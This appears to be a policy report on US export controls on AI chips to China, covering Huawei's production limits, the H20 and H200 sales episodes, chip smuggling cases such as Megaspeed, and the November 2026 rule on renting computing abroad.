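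These figures leave out other producers on both sides. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's AI computing power, with companies such as Cambricon making the rest. McGuire estimates that Google's own chips alone may have added a third to the American total in 2025. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Washington think tank IFP, compares the countries rather than the two companies. It uses China's capacity to make logic dies and memory to estimate Chinese output at 1 to 4 percent of American output in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026.

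Much of this Chinese output is assembled from foreign parts. When engineers took apart a Huawei 910C, they found logic dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips, and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC in breach of the export controls. The estimates for 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how many chips China could make alone, which depends on equipment, yield and memory.

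#### Equipment and yield

The United States and its allies keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a twofold advantage until 2030.

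Older machines also make it harder to produce large dies. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut dies, so a large die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip for which 70 percent of dies work. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. This probably explains why Huawei's new 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, while the 910C had two of about 665. At that defect rate, the change would raise the share of working dies from roughly 18 to 35 percent, but the chip is less powerful as a result.

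Limited access to chipmaking equipment constrains the quality of China's chips more than their number. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and that making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 of them. They attributed some of this capacity to SMIC's stockpiling of equipment. Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American equipment controls about six months late, if at all, and Chinese companies ordered years' worth of machines in the meantime.

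#### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the logic die, is the tightest limit on how many AI chips China can make. BIS controls HBM separately when it transfers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

Chinese buyers stockpiled about 13 million stacks before these controls took full effect. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the December 2024 announcement and the compliance date. That is a good argument for BIS's practice of giving companies little notice.

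The whole stock was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected it to run out around the end of 2025. Huawei would then depend on what the Chinese company CXMT could make, which they expected to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, so they concluded that Huawei's output would fall.

It seems to have risen instead. Epoch AI puts the number of chips with Chinese-made HBM at 240,000, close to what Patel and colleagues forecast. But Huawei also designed a version of the 950 for slower, more ordinary memory, which CXMT makes in large amounts, and planned to ship 750,000 of them. Another 430,000 of the year's chips use the remaining foreign stock and smuggled memory. Huawei found a use for the slower memory in the first stage of answering a request, when the chip reads the user's text, because that stage needs a lot of calculation and relatively little bandwidth.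 Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. The memory shortage should ease, with Nvidia having 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, but by then Nvidia's chips will get far more computing out of each gigabyte. Even under Epoch AI's very optimistic assumption about Chinese memory in 2030, Huawei would produce only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. These forecasts depend on yields and factory plans that Chinese companies do not publish, and the mistaken forecast for 2026 is another reason for caution.

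### China's share of the world's AI computing

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone has about 25 percent. The estimate divides estimated sales of the leading chips among owners using company accounts and analysts' reports. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a second estimate, based on customs records and Chinese production, that about 10 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to China and 72 percent to the United States.

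The lower figure excludes smuggled chips, which may explain much of the difference. The number of smuggled chips is very uncertain, and Epoch AI puts it between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Neither figure for China's share shows how much computing power Chinese companies rent in other countries. A Chinese developer may therefore have much more computing power than China's share suggests, at least until the restrictions of November 2026 take hold.

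Forecasts of the gap also depend on whether computing power is measured with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. IFP estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would gain between 21 and 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. The low figure assumes that Nvidia's newest chips use 8-bit numbers, and the high one assumes 4-bit numbers, which allow faster but less precise calculation. Comparisons of single chips have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reported that the gap had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold between the 910C and Nvidia's B200. Epoch AI now puts the gap between the 950 and the B300 at nearly sevenfold and expects it to reach 17.5-fold in 2027. Nvidia's chips have improved quickly, but part of the apparent widening comes from counting 4-bit operations.

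### The gap between models

The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American, so the gap between them is a rough measure of how far China is behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months, based on benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The leading open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI (October 2026) found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

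Estimates of the gap vary with the measure used. On Epoch AI's general index of capability, open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

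It is even unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. That post found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index, found that the gap was widest in December 2024, at nearly ten months, and has since shrunk to between two and three and a half months.

The leaders' advantage in usefulness can also grow while their lead in months stays the same. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. A three-month delay is short for a company that wants a cheap chatbot, but it could matter a great deal in cyber defence or AI research, particularly if the leader can use its best model to build the next one.

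None of these measures shows how far behind China would be without the controls. They compare released models, and they don't separate the effect of a developer's nationality from the effect of its decision to give weights away. Raschka calculates that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind the closed frontier, twice as far as Kimi, even though Amazon can buy as many chips as it can afford. So a developer can fall months behind for reasons other than export controls, and a Chinese developer can come close to the frontier despite them.

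A small gap between Chinese and American models does not prove that the controls have failed. Chinese developers have trained mostly on American chips, including some bought legally, some smuggled in and some rented abroad. The first controls, in October 2022, covered only chips that combined a TPP of at least 4,800 with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the A800 and H800 until BIS dropped the connection test in 2023. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on a few thousand H800s. Its success is better evidence against the 2022 rule than against chip controls in general.

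The shortage may be clearer in revenue and spending than in benchmark scores. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, and McGuire reports that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on data centres as Chinese ones. He blames the lack of chips. Lower prices and weaker demand for paid software in China would also produce similar figures.

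### Do the controls starve China or spur it on?

McGuire thinks the controls are leaving China badly short of computing power, as do Patel and colleagues. DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its main constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. Patel and colleagues also say that without the controls, DeepSeek would have released its next models sooner, Huawei would have made many more chips, and China would have been better placed to export them.

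Critics reply that the controls give China a reason to replace American technology. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends letting Nvidia and its American rival AMD sell China capable chips, though not their best, so that Chinese companies have less to gain from improving their own. Otherwise Huawei might one day match American chips and take customers around the world. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that Britain restricted exports of textile machinery and know-how during the Industrial Revolution, but its rivals acquired both.

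The textile example shows that controls rarely last, but a delay of a few years, which meant little to the cotton trade, could matter a lot in AI. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* makes the more modest claim that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts.

Part of the dispute comes from treating two kinds of control as one. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, while controls on equipment and memory prevent Huawei from making enough chips for them. Huawei's problem has been supply. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could produce over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if there were HBM for every logic die China could make. As long as supply is the problem, a ban on Nvidia's chips cannot do much to increase Huawei's output, and IFP is right that American chips would mostly add to China's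 computing power rather than replace Chinese chips.

In the longer run, the critics have a better case. Guaranteed customers make it easier to finance factories. They also help Huawei improve its software, because developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults that Huawei can fix. That software is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI thinks this could make Huawei's chips improve faster than their specifications suggest. By early 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper.

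But selling China more chips probably wouldn't relieve this pressure. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, long before the AI chip controls. After Washington allowed the H20 back into China in August 2025, the Chinese government told its companies in September not to buy Nvidia's products. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from a think tank that favours such sales, concludes that the American ban had been giving Beijing the protected market it wanted. McGuire thinks Beijing discouraged the purchases to bargain for better chips. If ITIF is right, though, Beijing would protect Huawei with or without American controls, which weakens the argument that the controls drive substitution.

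Scarcity has also pushed Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek wrote software to get around the H800's slow connections, and Chinese companies have learned to serve many users at once from limited hardware. But DeepSeek publishes much of its work, so American developers can apply the same methods to many more chips. Efficiency helps China catch up only if Chinese developers find new methods faster than their rivals can copy them.

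### What evidence would settle the dispute?

The clearest sign of successful substitution would be a frontier model that a Chinese company trained entirely on Chinese chips when it could have used Nvidia's. In 2025 Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips at 30 percent utilisation. That showed that Ascend chips can train a large model, but Huawei had strong reasons to use its own chips, and 6,000 is a small number by frontier standards. DeepSeek, an outside customer, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. If a developer made the same attempt now and stayed with Huawei, that would be strong evidence for the critics, especially if its next model arrived on time.

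Huawei's output in 2027 will also help show how well the controls are working, because the old stock of foreign memory should have run out by then. If output keeps growing on Chinese HBM well beyond Epoch AI's forecast, China is replacing what it can't get because of the controls. If Huawei has to rely on smuggled memory or on chips with slower memory, the controls are still holding it back a lot.

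The lag between Chinese and American models will become a better test of chip controls as the gap in computing power widens. By 2028, Nvidia may be producing a hundred times as much computing power as Huawei can with Chinese memory. If Chinese models were still only about three months behind then, on both private and public benchmarks, a shortage of chips would be very unlikely to be what limits China's best models, unless their developers were getting most of their computing power from smuggled or rented American chips. A lag that grew to a year or more would favour McGuire's view. To tell whether Chinese developers were keeping up by using chips more efficiently or by getting American ones, researchers would also need to know how much computation went into each model and which chips supplied it, and developers often keep both secret.

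## What happened when Washington let China buy better chips?

In 2025 and again in 2026, the United States let Nvidia sell China a chip it had blocked. Each time, the Chinese government held its companies back from buying. These episodes are the closest thing to a test in China of the case for promoting exports, especially the hope that Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia's chips will stay dependent on its CUDA software.

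### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chips. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, then took a $4.5 billion loss on unsold stock and supply commitments. In July the company announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from Chinese sales in return. The deal was legally weak, because the US Constitution bans taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee for a licence application. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had published no rule requiring the payment.

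Howard Lutnick, America's commerce secretary, said on television in July that the idea was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found the remark insulting. Also in July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, which the company denied building. In September Chinese officials told companies to stop buying. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to late October.

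### The terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump offered China a much better chip, the H200, though Nvidia has brought out two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy* calls the administration's reasoning "strategic obsolescence". The United States would sell older but still powerful chips, reserve the newest for itself, take a quarter of the revenue and keep Chinese developers using American software.

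BIS put the offer into effect on 15 January 2026. It would consider applications case by case if the exporter met these conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Performance ceiling | Total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second | Sales of Blackwell and later chips |
| Availability | The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule | New chips designed to fit just under the ceiling |
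| Volume cap | Shipments to China and Macau do not exceed half of US shipments of the same product | China gaining computing power faster than the United States |
| US supply | Exports neither delay American orders nor take factory capacity from American customers | Shortages in the United States |
| Testing | An independent American laboratory tests samples from every shipment on US soil | Shipping a better chip than the licence describes |
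| Customer checks | The buyer secures the site and screens its users, and the exporter lists remote users from China and seven other places | Military or blacklisted organisations renting the chips |

The volume cap allows more chips than it appears to, because it counts past American sales as well as current ones. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that it would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s, with about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026. Epoch AI later published a higher estimate of Huawei's output, which implies that a million H200s would roughly match what Huawei makes in the year, still a very large addition.

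Testing also gave the government a way to tax the chips, a use the rule does not mention. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia could have shipped it straight to China, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent from anywhere except the United States. The chips therefore had to pass through American customs, where, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), they incurred a 25 percent tariff. Trump got his quarter share through this import tax, which avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes.

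The customer checks are probably the weakest condition. BIS said it would routinely confirm what exporters certified, but the buyer does the screening, and American officials would struggle to see who was using a data centre in China. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies abroad, so Alibaba had a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Hangzhou than for one in Malaysia.

### How many H200s reached China?

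Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Wang and Delach report that early in the year the Chinese government authorised 400,000 for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but that the companies did not immediately make firm purchases. The US State Department also caused some of the delay by pressing for tighter terms and a security review. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that David Peters, a Commerce Department official, told a House committee on 24 February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China.

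Nvidia had by then restarted production for Chinese customers. It made about 250,000 more H200s, reportedly paused in early March to wait for Beijing, and announced in mid-March that it would resume. By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. In July The Information, a technology publication, reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of the chips for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. According to the report, officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference, which means running models for users.

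Deliveries first appeared in Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to 25 October, which include $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China. At the reported price of $27,000 a chip, that would be about 89,000 H200s. These sales made up about 2 percent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue that quarter.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cited two people who estimated that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster note, so the chips in Hong Kong had already completed the export that US licences govern. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the stockpile would have added roughly 30 percent to the computing power that China had at the end of 2025.

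On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia while chief executive Jensen Huang was briefly absent, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200s and similar chips to China. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company's chair, Harvey Jones, spoke only in general terms of "national security dynamics" changing its market. Huang was back in charge by early December, but the sales had not resumed.

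Supporters of controls had feared that the January rule would give China a great deal of computing power, and it could have. Few chips reached China, mainly because Beijing would not let them in. If Beijing had decided differently, it could have released hundreds of thousands of them within weeks.

### Why did Beijing hold its companies back?

Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export controls. At list price, that order was worth more than $35 billion, almost fifteen times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the October quarter.

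The Chinese government had other priorities. Wang and Delach read Chinese state media and policy commentary on the H200 and found that much of it treated the return of American chips as a trap. The usual example was the H20, because Washington had let Chinese companies build systems around it and then stopped the supply without warning. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argued in December 2025 that temporarily loosening export controls could not repair the damage to trust.

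Commentators also worried that Nvidia would take customers from Chinese chipmakers. Officials considered requiring companies to buy a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order. Suspicions that Nvidia's chips might contain hidden surveillance or shut-off functions strengthened the case against using them, at least in critical systems. Commentators described CUDA much as American advocates do. A July 2025 interview in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, warned that Nvidia used CUDA to lock in its customers and called for a Chinese alternative.

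Chinese companies do depend on Nvidia, as the case for promoting exports assumes, and will pay a great deal to keep using its chips. This dependence has given Washington less influence than advocates of exports hoped, because the Chinese government understands it and can overrule the companies. Washington also cannot easily reassure Beijing, because supplying chips gives the United States influence only if it might withdraw them, and that possibility is Beijing's main reason for refusing to rely on them.

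The limits reported in July show how China can get some of the benefit of Nvidia's chips while avoiding much of the dependence on them. Nvidia's chips would be used for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while Huawei and its Chinese rivals would get the inference work. IFP cites a forecast that inference would account for as much as two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, so the part of the market reserved for Chinese chips may well be the larger one. Still, developers who train models on Nvidia's chips keep writing code for Nvidia's CUDA software rather than for Huawei's.

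A year of interrupted sales is a poor test of a strategy that needs many years to work. Beijing might have behaved differently if Washington had never stopped H20 sales, or if it had offered Blackwell. The result is also weak evidence about sales to countries such as Brazil or Indonesia, which have no equivalent of Huawei to protect. But two of the promotion case's predictions about China have now failed. American permission did not bring large sales, and it did not stop Beijing from favouring Chinese chips.

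### Do sales to China take chips from American buyers?

The January rule requires exporters to certify that Chinese orders will not leave American customers short, but it includes no method for checking this. In March 2026, IFP proposed a method that treats chips already in Nvidia's warehouses separately from chips the company would have to make.

For chips in stock, IFP asks whether any American customer would buy them at the price China is paying. Sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, which suggests few would. But cloud companies had rented out all the older Nvidia chips they owned, and the typical price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025. American sellers were asking $30,000 to $34,000 online for a chip that China could reportedly get for $27,000. Large American buyers negotiate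 private discounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Chinese price was a bargain. IFP judged the public evidence of diversion weak and drew up questions for BIS to ask the companies in confidence.

Its conclusion about new chips is much firmer. Making an H200 for China takes a chip from an American customer if both orders need the same input, that input is scarce, and it would otherwise have gone into the American order. AI chips need advanced silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory and a packaging process that joins the two, and all three were scarce in 2026. TSMC's chief executive had said demand for one kind of advanced wafer was three times what the company could make, and the three main memory manufacturers had sold their whole output for the year. The best evidence for the last condition is that when Nvidia paused H200 production in March, it reportedly moved the capacity to Vera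 Rubin chips to meet American demand.

IFP then calculated the cost using memory. An H200 contains six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, contains eight of the same type. The stacks in 100,000 H200s would therefore supply 75,000 B200s. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000, compared with 15,840 for the H200, which gives:

(75,000 × 36,000) ÷ (100,000 × 15,840) ≈ 1.7

On these figures, American buyers lose 1.7 units of computing power for every unit that China gains. The calculation assumes that memory makers cannot produce any more stacks and that every B200 would go to an American customer. If about three-quarters did, in line with the US share of the world's AI computing, the ratio would fall to about 1.3. The loss is also temporary, since factories eventually catch up. Dean Ball's point that foreign orders encourage factories to expand is reasonable over several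 years, but two of the three memory makers did not expect their new plants to reach mass production before 2027.

IFP calculates that the 250,000 H200s Nvidia made for China in early 2026 used enough memory for about 187,000 B200s. Any H200s that ended up in the Hong Kong stockpile reduced the computing power available to American customers without giving China any.

### The bills in Congress

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and Congress left it out of the final bill that December. The supply condition in the January rule is a milder version of this requirement, and BIS can interpret or withdraw it without asking Congress.

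A successor, the AI Overwatch Act, has got further. The bill, led in the Senate by the Republican Jim Banks, would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. H200 sales could therefore continue case by case, but Congress could object. An earlier House version modelled this review on the one for arms sales. That precedent is discouraging for the bill's supporters, because the president can veto a resolution against an arms sale and Congress has never blocked a sale that way.

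*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add the act to this year's defence bill along with two others, one on tracking chips and one on chipmaking equipment. Support grew after senators questioned Huang about smuggling on 3 December. On 9 December, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the House's final version of the defence bill included all three and that Congress was on course to pass it within days. If McGuire is right that Beijing turned down older chips to bargain for better ones, the ban would deny it those better chips until at least the middle of 2028.

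## How do controlled chips reach China, and can it be prevented?

Chinese companies get access to American AI chips that the US government has not approved for them in three ways: diversion through third countries, purchases by their foreign subsidiaries, and renting from data centres abroad. Diversion has been illegal throughout. Renting was mostly legal until November 2026, and exporters and the government disagree about what the subsidiaries could legally buy during part of 2025 and 2026.

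### How many chips take each route?

Smuggling is hidden, so estimates of its scale span wide ranges. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a Washington think tank report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, uses press reports and other scattered evidence to estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is higher partly because it runs to the end of 2025.

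Court cases offer a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate. Federal prosecutors in New York allege that one group conspired to divert about $2.5 billion of servers. At $300,000 for a server with eight H200s, roughly the Chinese street price in late 2025, that sum would buy about 67,000 chips, or a tenth of Epoch AI's median. If the allegation is true, the low end of Epoch AI's range looks conservative. The Commerce and Justice departments say they have charged 17 people in six separate investigations under the Trump administration, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

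Prices suggest that smuggling has become harder. The Chinese street price of such a server tripled between October 2025 and October 2026, from little more than Americans were paying. Chinese demand also grew over that period and AI chips became scarce everywhere, so enforcement probably explains only part of the rise.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for the other two routes. Customs records do not distinguish a chip bound for a Chinese company's Malaysian office from any other chip bound for Malaysia. The evidence on renting comes from individual cases. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre that would serve INF Tech, a Shanghai developer. In January 2025, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend about $6.8 billion that year on AI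 computing outside China, a figure ByteDance disputed. If the figure was roughly right, ByteDance alone planned to spend more legally on computing abroad than the amount involved in the biggest smuggling case that prosecutors have brought.

### Was there a gap for subsidiaries?

The AI Diffusion Rule took over the headquarters test for the most powerful class of chips but left the test for the weaker class unchanged. When BIS then declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could not be sure whether the older requirement for the most powerful chips still applied to sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

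BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 said that the licence requirement had stayed in force throughout. BIS reasoned that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, and that its promise not to enforce the rule covered only the licences the rule had newly required for particular destinations. But Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises companies on these rules, describes a "lack of clarity" from May 2025 about which parts of the Diffusion Rule still applied.

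BIS has the better legal argument. A gap would have let Chinese subsidiaries buy the best chips freely while they still needed a licence for weaker ones, which no regulator would have intended. But BIS left the question open for more than a year, so companies had a plausible reason to go ahead with sales. The guidance did little about chips already in place, since BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing them for now.

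### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a large buyer of Nvidia's chips. Evertiq cites earlier reporting that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of them in two years, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals. Neither figure is an estimate of smuggling. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) notes that Megaspeed is also suspected of renting chips to Chinese companies. It could have done that without moving any servers to China.

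The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Singapore's police spent a year examining whether servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence. Megaspeed says it takes export controls seriously and has hired an American law firm to count all its chips.

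On 8 December 2026, federal prosecutors added Megaspeed to the New York case. They allege that three men conspired to send servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). One of the men, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the American server maker Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors say Liaw had a broker use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers for Megaspeed, some with Blackwell chips (Farrell, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). Some of Megaspeed's customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

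Much less is established. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker whom prosecutors charged in March, signed a plea agreement in September. The clearest physical evidence is a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips in a Shanghai data centre, which Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) links to a former Megaspeed executive. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, said it had shipped it to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). The rack proves that diversion happened, but it is little evidence of what became of the rest of Megaspeed's chips.

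Before Huang acknowledged the smuggling to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Nvidia had said it had found no evidence of diversion to China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the senators Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed after visits to Megaspeed's data centres, because "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". In his written statement, Huang maintained that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer that was diverting them.

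The methods prosecutors describe would defeat the checks exporters mostly rely on. According to prosecutors, the server maker put a hold on sales to Megaspeed in February 2025, but the orders continued (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked*). A front company gets around a hold, particularly if someone senior at the seller is helping. The conspirators also allegedly set out replica servers for inspectors to find after the real ones had left for China.

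### The rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is the first American rule aimed at renting chips. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

The licence requirement starts at 12 million TPP of computing for Chinese and other restricted customers, and BIS will review applications case by case. The threshold is low enough that three racks of 72 GB300 chips each would just exceed it, and Indosat's Jakarta purchase would be about seven times the threshold. A developer could still spread its work over many small, unconnected data centres, which would be adequate for answering users' requests but very awkward for training a large model.

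The rule covers data centres "wherever located" and depends on where the customer is based, although Johnson describes it as restricting data centres in embargoed countries. It took effect on 19 November, not after 90 days as Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports. The 90 days apply only to data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold. They have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions".

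BIS also requires data centres, exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must check whether anyone in China, Macau or the embargoed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Access through an intermediary also counts, so a data centre has to know its customers' customers. It may also have to know what they use the chips for, because BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, and the same chips can also train AI models.

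The rule has two remaining legal weaknesses. First, Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about past rentals "contestable", which is fair given BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing. BIS may not need to win that argument, because a data centre that depends on new American chips has reason to comply whatever the legal status of its old contracts. Second, the rule applies to chips that someone exports or transfers abroad, so on its face it does not cover a data centre in Virginia that rents computing to a company in Shanghai.

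### What the rule costs in five markets

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

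This conflicts with the policy of promoting American AI. The government is offering foreign buyers full-stack packages while making chip deliveries to five promising markets slower and less certain. The delays and uncertainty mainly burden local operators, the buyers who most want to own their AI infrastructure. But American cloud companies can see who is using their chips, so a shift towards these companies would help the government enforce its controls.

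Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that he expected the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asian data centres, with Malaysia hit hardest (cited in 박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). Washington intended some of that loss, because Chinese renters were part of the demand. The avoidable loss is business from local customers, such as hospitals and banks, that buy their computing elsewhere because their supplier is waiting for a licence. The rule took effect only weeks ago, and no figures for this avoidable loss exist yet.

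The rule also gives governments a reason to police the trade themselves. BIS can add countries to the list, and says it will consider import restrictions and other penalties for those that tolerate evasion. Malaysia said on 12 November that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips. Singapore is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that both countries have intensified their investigations. BIS needs the help of local police and customs officers to enter a warehouse in Johor.

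### What could each remedy verify?

Some remedies track where a chip is, while others identify who is using it. A tracker can prove that a server is still in Malaysia, but it can't stop a customer in Shanghai from renting it. Even careful customer checks don't stop someone from taking the server out of the country by lorry.

| Remedy | What it can verify | Readiness | Likely objection from buyers |
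|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Who the customer is and who owns it, on paper | Usable now within one company; harder across several | Disclosure of owners and business plans |
| Inspections | Whether servers are at the declared site that day | Usable now | Strangers in private data centres |
| Location signals | That a chip is within a certain distance | Nvidia and its trade association disagree | Fear of surveillance or a hidden off-switch |
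| Tracking by the maker | Where chips are, if they keep reporting | Nvidia has deployed a system | Nvidia learns about their operations |
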